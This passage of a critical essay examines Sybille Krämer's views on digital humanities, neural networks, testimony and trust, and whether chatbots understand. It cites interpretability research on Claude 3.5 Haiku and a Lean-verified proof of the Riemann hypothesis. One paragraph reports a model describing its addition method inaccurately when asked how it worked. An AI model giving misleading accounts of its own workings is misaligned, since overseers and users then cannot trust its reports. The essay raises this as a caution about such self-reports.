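The papyri also fit poorly with Krämer's definition of the digital humanities. In the 2025 book, she locates the field's methodological core in the mostly statistical analysis of collections too large for people to survey. Nunn objects that this reduces a varied field to one part of it and leaves out annotation and digital editions. He also points out that she borrows "smart data" from the literary scholar Christof Schöch, who used it to argue for smaller, carefully cleaned collections. He credits her with widening the definition when she turns to Herculaneum, where the units of study are single letters.

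The criticism holds, even though Krämer warned readers that terms like "digital humanities" simplify. Her own work on datafication supports it. Her account of markup is about annotation, and the Bergen project is a digital edition. If the field consisted only of large-scale counting, most of her best evidence that people make data would come from outside it.

There is a similar tension in her article *Should we really ‘hermeneutise’ the Digital Humanities* (2023), which criticises scholars who present computational methods as a form of interpretation. She is surely right about the distances between A, B and C, since a program can calculate them without interpreting anything. Computation and interpretation are harder to separate during markup, because an encoder who tags "Florence" as a woman has already interpreted the sentence. Krämer accepts that no research is purely quantitative. The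 two activities may be different in kind, but scholars need both to produce even a single usable file.

### From Lovelace's table to neural networks

Krämer calls the computer a "diagrammatic machine" because, she argues, it processes tables and other flat arrangements internally as well as displaying them on a screen. She supports this by tracing a line of development from Ada Lovelace through Alan Turing to present-day machine learning.

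In 1843 Lovelace published a plan for a calculation on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Krämer stresses that this first computer program has the form of a table. Its rows list the operations in order, with the numbers to use and the place for each result. Turing's tables, from 1936, specify what his theoretical machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, given its current state and the symbol it reads.

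The last step is the convolutional neural network, a type of program that people use mainly for recognising images. It treats an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which calculates new grids from the previous ones. A strip of four pixels, two dark and two bright, is enough to show the basic operation:

```
pixels:     0    0    9    9
weights:   -1   +1

(-1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0
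(-1 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 9
(-1 × 9) + (1 × 9) = 0
```

The program slides the two weights along the strip, multiplying and adding at each position. The result is 0, 9, 0, and the 9 marks the edge between dark and bright. Later layers can combine edges into corners and corners into shapes. Krämer's comparison is helpful up to here because it shows that what looks like seeing is arithmetic on rows and columns, and that a person could do a small part of it on paper.

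Lovelace worked out her own table and Turing specified his, but a network's weights come from training. They usually start out more or less random. The program compares its answer with the correct label, such as "cat", calculates how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process. This is learning from data. A trained network has the same layers as an untrained one and differs only in its weights.

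In the Leipzig theses, Krämer rejects the idea that neural networks learn autonomously from experience. She argues that people have to label the examples and decide when to stop training, and that the network needs constant feedback about its errors. She is right about the first two, but she counts the feedback, known as backpropagation, as interaction between human and machine, although the program calculates it automatically. Her argument also concerns supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, while large language models get most of their training from unlabelled text.

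The word "surface" also loses part of its meaning when applied to a network. Artificial flatness requires that what matters is in view, and nobody looks at a network's middle layers. Krämer acknowledges this and adds that these hidden surfaces give people neither an overview nor control. Lovelace's table and the network still share only the arrangement in rows and columns, and only approximately, because a layer typically consists of many stacked grids.

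Feige is wary more generally of histories that trace digitization back to Leibniz or the alphabet, because they make the past look like an unfinished version of the present. He compares this to the way Franz Kafka's work let readers see earlier writers as his forerunners, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. Lovelace supports Krämer's account better than this objection suggests, since she was already writing instructions for a machine. The step from Turing to neural networks is more doubtful. Someone who knew only the tables of Lovelace (1843) and Turing (1936) could have expected faster machines with longer tables, but would have had little reason to expect machines that work out the entries from examples.

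## Trust, testimony and chatbots

Many people now ask chatbots for facts and accept answers they can't check, much as they have always done with other people. Krämer worked for years on testimony, in which people accept someone's word as a source of knowledge because they can't check the matter themselves. Her view of chatbots is easier to judge with that work in mind.

### Why witnesses need trust

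In an essay on witnessing, Krämer uses the example of someone who testifies that a traffic light was green. By the time anyone asks, the light has changed many times, and the people asking were not there to see it. When the Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften (2020) announced her lecture *Der Verlust des Vertrauens* ("The Loss of Trust"), it made the point that testimony is not proof and depends on trust because the hearers cannot observe the event themselves. This trust is risky. Krämer mentions psychological studies showing how easily the senses mislead people, especially chance witnesses, and adds that a witness can always lie.

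In her chapter "Bearing Witness as Truth Practice", which Jones and Woods (2023) introduce in *The Palgrave Handbook of Testimony and Culture*, Krämer describes the "basic grammar" of testimony as a relation between a witness, an audience and an event. She also distinguishes between what is believable (*glaubhaft*) and what is worthy of belief (*glaubwürdig*), and thinks testimony has to be both. German lawyers mostly use *glaubhaft* for statements and *glaubwürdig* for people. Testimony can meet one standard without the other, as when a liar tells a plausible story or an honest person tells an implausible one.

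The chapter's subtitle describes truth-telling in testimony as both discursive and existential. Discursive truth, on the natural reading, is the truth of what the witness says, which other evidence can confirm or refute. Existential truth can't be separated from the person who lived through the event. It matters most for survivors of war and genocide, whose testimony Krämer places at the centre of cultural research on witnessing.

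A well-known case from the psychoanalyst Dori Laub, not from Krämer, shows the difference. A survivor of Auschwitz remembered seeing four chimneys blow up during the prisoners' uprising of 1944. Historians objected that only one had. Laub replied that she was testifying to the fact that prisoners had resisted at all, in a place where resistance seemed unthinkable. Her statement about the chimneys was false, but few people would call her an unreliable witness to what the uprising meant to those who saw it.

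Existential truth still depends on at least the ordinary fact that the witness was there. In 1995 a Swiss musician published a moving childhood memoir of the camps under the name Binjamin Wilkomirski. When researchers established that he had spent the war in Switzerland, the book lost its standing as testimony, although its text had not changed. Hearers can also check accounts against each other. Jones and Woods describe how the historian Christopher Browning compared many survivors' accounts and looked for a shared core. This reduces the need to trust any one witness, but historians still have to trust that the witnesses didn't all make the same mistake.

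### What fakes damage

Krämer turned the lecture into an essay, which Schicha, Stapf and Sell (2021) published in *Medien und Wahrheit*, a volume on disinformation. In it she qualifies Immanuel Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, that people should have the courage to use their own understanding. She accepts it as a warning against blind faith in authority. But we could justify surprisingly little of what we know without pointing to a source. We know even our own date of birth only from other people. Krämer calls us "epistemically dependent beings" and says that what others tell us becomes knowledge only when we believe and trust them.

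Krämer writes that with internet access everywhere, people seem to have become witnesses all the time, but that digital technology has also made it much easier to deceive. Early hopes that computers would spread knowledge and reduce discrimination have given way to alarm about fake news and echo chambers. She thinks the alarm is as one-sided as the hopes were. Her advice to journalists is fairly traditional in that she sees their core task, however they balance reporting and commentary, as supplying information that people can trust and use to form their own opinions. She also wants to keep the idea that truth involves some correspondence, however complex, between what people say and how the world is.

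In the essay's epigraph, the journalist Barbara Hans says that talk of fake news is really about trust. The philosopher Dieter Mersch develops this idea in *Factuality and Testimony Denial* (2023), where he argues that fakes harm the social function of testimony more than the distinction between true and false. He reasons roughly that societies have managed without a criterion that separates truth from falsehood in every case, since philosophers have never found one, but depend on the expectation that people mostly mean what they say. On his account, courts punish false testimony more severely than everyday lies because it damages the legal system as well as the person it misleads. When fakes become common enough, he argues, people stop taking one another's word and can hardly cooperate at all.

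A case from the war between Israel and Hamas supports him. *Media of Verification* (Bennke, 2023) describes a photograph, reportedly of the burnt body of an Israeli baby, that Israel's prime minister shared in October 2023. An American influencer called it AI-generated and posted the result from an online AI detector as evidence. A digital forensics expert at Berkeley found no sign of this in the picture. Knowing that such pictures could be forged was enough to make people doubt this one.

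The example also shows why Mersch needs the distinction between true and false. The influencer's claim did harm because it was wrong, and Mersch grants that nobody can assess testimony without some concept of truth. He is less convincing when he dismisses digital forensics for relying on circumstantial evidence and so repeating the problem. Most readers did have to take the Berkeley expert's word, but that is a reason to want trustworthy experts, and it doesn't make their methods useless.

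Some evidence suggests that better fact-checking alone won't help much. Schicha and colleagues cite a study of Germany's 2017 election campaign, which found that fact-checks seldom reached the places where people shared fake news. The public broadcaster published its corrections on its own website, while many of the people who had seen the false stories were following the far-right AfD or the *Epoch Times* on Facebook. People who never see a correction haven't rejected it, so the study doesn't show how much of the problem is distrust and how much is corrections not reaching people.

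### The argument about chatbots

Krämer's 2025 book has a chapter on why chatbots don't understand what they "answer". As Nunn summarises it, she rejects every attempt to describe them in human terms, but she doesn't call them stupid. She describes them as "alternative, non-human forms of practised intelligence". Her argument can be set out like this:

1. People who calculate with signs set the meaning aside for a time and then return to it.
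2. Language models work on statistics about pieces of text and never return to the meaning.
3. So they don't understand what they produce.
4. Speech acts, such as asserting or promising, require intentions and the capacity to act, and chatbots have neither.
5. Nothing that is cut off from all understanding counts as communication.
6. So an exchange with a chatbot is not communication.

The first premise comes from her reading of Leibniz. In the letter version of the multiplication, the person who set the problem reads HADI as 7038 at the end. The second premise concerns how a language model works. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. From these numbers the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. No step in this procedure corresponds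 to reading HADI as 7038. Krämer stresses that all this depends on writing, not speech.

Krämer proposes the term "technical mediation" (*technische Mediation*) instead of "communication". In her view, a chatbot is a medium between an individual user and the collective memory that has accumulated in large bodies of data. People remain responsible for judging whether the output is true.

Her work on testimony suggests that a chatbot's answers aren't testimony, however much they sound like it, though Nunn doesn't report that she draws this conclusion. Jones and Woods quote a definition of testimony on which speakers make themselves accountable for the truth of what they tell us. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a treaty has no reputation to lose and no oath to break, and it hasn't witnessed any events. Relying on its answers is therefore more like relying on an instrument. The comparison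 is imperfect, since we can test a thermometer against known temperatures before we use it, whereas a chatbot will answer questions on which nobody has tested it.

### Does communication need two who understand?

Krämer directs her fifth premise against Elena Esposito, a sociologist who has argued since 2017 that we should understand algorithms as artificial communication rather than artificial intelligence. Esposito agrees that the machines don't think or understand, but she asks why people can still get something new and relevant from them, as they do from a conversation.

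Esposito's answer draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication takes place when a receiver understands something as a message and can respond to it. It can't consist in transferring thoughts, because nobody has access to anyone else's. Esposito argues that algorithms can take part in communication without a mind, because they draw on what huge numbers of people have written, linked and clicked. The result can inform a user even though nobody ever had the thought it expresses.

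According to Nunn, Krämer replies that understanding is essential even for Luhmann. That is correct, but for Luhmann the receiver has to understand, and the user of a chatbot usually does, though the chatbot does not. To deny that this exchange is communication, Krämer needs the stronger premise that both sides must understand.

At a railway station, a computer joins recorded phrases into "The 9.14 to Hamburg will depart from platform 6", and passengers understand it although no announcer ever spoke that sentence. Most of us would say that the railway has communicated with its passengers. This fits Krämer's idea of mediation quite well, because the railway company wants people on the right platform and is responsible for mistakes. A chatbot's advice about a rash is different because, although the company that runs the chatbot wants the advice to be good, nobody there meant that particular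 sentence or knows that it exists.

Part of the disagreement is about how to use a word. Krämer's usage makes it harder to forget that people are responsible, but "mediation" describes rather weakly what happens when users argue with a chatbot, change their minds and pass on what they have learned. Esposito's usage makes it easier to explain why they do these things.

### What happens between the words

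Whether language models "never return to the meaning" depends partly on what goes on inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced some of the calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplied "Austin". They found that the steps leading to this answer included internal activity corresponding to Texas, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

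The experiment is good evidence that something in the model stood for Texas and affected the result. "Token statistics" correctly describes the model's input and output but leaves out this intermediate step. The researchers also found that the model chose a rhyme word before it started the line that would end with it. This is modest planning, far from the intention to be believed that an assertion requires.

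Krämer could answer that the internal pattern for Texas is only one more sign, and that manipulating signs can't connect it with the actual place. But people who have never been to Texas also know about it from maps, films and other people's words, and Krämer's own account of testimony implies that most knowledge is like this. So learning about Texas at second hand can't be what prevents this connection in a model. A better reply is that such people have also seen towns, felt heat and been wrong about places they later visited, and can use this experience to make sense of what they read. This reply is plausible for models trained mainly on text, but it becomes weaker as developers train models on images and let them act and observe the results.

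Another finding supports Krämer's caution. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, and combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, not the method it had used. We therefore can't treat a chatbot's account of its own workings as eyewitness testimony.

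The evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, although translating internal activity into text was going better. These studies make the second premise doubtful if "meaning" refers to internal states that stand for things and guide the output. They don't settle whether a model grasps anything as a person does, and researchers may need a clearer account of grasping before any experiment can settle it.

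### A proof that nobody has to take on trust

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. He guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

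The proof doesn't refute Krämer, because she denies only that language models understand, not that they perform well. Checking the proof even illustrates her view of calculation. The program that checks a Lean proof compares each line with fixed rules, as the person with the letter tables does, without understanding what a prime number is. A process that involves no understanding can therefore produce a correct proof.

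Finding a proof is harder to fit into her account. The rules of logic determine which steps are allowed but not which are worth taking, and mathematicians who understood the problem very well had failed to find the right ones for 167 years. Anyone who holds that Claude understood nothing has to accept that this kind of search doesn't require understanding. That position is coherent, but it makes denying understanding less informative, and readers who take "chatbots don't understand" as a guide to what AI can't do will be badly misled.

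The proof is also hard to explain as "technical mediation". No collective memory contained it, so Claude can't simply have passed it on to Alpöge. Krämer's older account of operative writing fits the proof much better, because in that account people have always used signs to produce new results. She would lose little by describing language models as a new kind of symbolic machine and dropping the comparison with a go-between.

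Her claim that people must judge the truth of the output holds here in a reduced form. Nobody is going to read 17 million lines, but mathematicians can judge whether the short formal statement at the end matches Riemann's conjecture and whether the checking program works, so they don't have to take Claude's word for anything. Most questions people ask chatbots, such as what a contract clause implies or why a war began, have no equivalent of Lean, so users still have to compare sources and decide whom to trust.

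### Digital enlightenment

Krämer's remedy for the problems of the digital world is "digital enlightenment" (*digitale Aufklärung*), which would extend the ideal of thinking for oneself to the handling of data. She was tentative at first, asking in the abstract for her IFK fellowship whether such a thing was "actually necessary". The problems she named there were the opacity of algorithms, a pace that doesn't suit human bodies or societies, and networks that turn out to be data traps. In the 2020 essay for librarians, she calls for digital enlightenment outright. She concedes that no nation has fully put the original Enlightenment into practice and that it didn't prevent colonialism, but she values it as a standard for criticising what exists.

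The goal is maturity and sovereignty in dealing with data. Krämer says good ideas won't be enough and institutions have to create structures that make sovereignty possible. Her proposals for libraries are reasonably concrete, and a library director could budget for them. She wants libraries to work on standards and metadata and to join strategic projects, including political ones, that connect collections nationally and internationally.

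It offers much less to someone with a phone. "Sovereignty" could mean the skill to understand what happens to one's data, the legal right to stop it, or public alternatives to commercial services, which require different measures. A course can teach the skill, but the right requires legislation such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which since 2018 has let people see and in many cases delete what companies hold about them. Krämer doesn't say which she considers most urgent, or who should pay.

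Her remedy also doesn't quite match her diagnosis. If the trouble is that people no longer know whom to trust, sovereignty over data addresses it only indirectly, since a person can manage her data expertly and still believe a liar. The 2021 essay comes closer when it says that people think for themselves on the basis of information from sources they trust. Bennke adds some of the missing detail by arguing that techniques and institutions of verification also produce trust. His examples include journalists' checks on their sources, seals on shipping containers and certificates for software. He adds that the certifiers need to be certified too, so these arrangements shift the need for trust to fewer and better-known places without removing it.

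Mersch expects little from "a new form of enlightenment", which he associates with digital forensics and technical fixes. He wants a public sphere outside digital media, where people vouch in person for what they say. His proposal is at least as vague as Krämer's and harder to imagine in a country of eighty million people.

According to Nunn, Krämer presents open access, the free online publication of research, in the 2025 book as a case where the vision and the reality differ greatly. She thinks digital means can in principle solve the problems of digitization, as long as those means remain part of a culture's social, economic, legal and political arrangements. She ends by calling for "epistemic patience" and "cultural confidence".

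One of Bennke's examples shows what epistemic patience means in practice. On 17 October 2023 an explosion at the al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza killed and injured an unknown number of civilians, and the warring parties blamed each other. Just over a month later, Human Rights Watch reported that the cause was a rocket-propelled munition of a type that Palestinian armed groups commonly use. It was still investigating exactly where the munition had come from. Readers who withheld judgement in the meantime showed epistemic patience. They could wait because an organisation had the staff to investigate and a reputation to protect, and because, unlike the diplomats and governments involved, they didn't have to decide anything that week.
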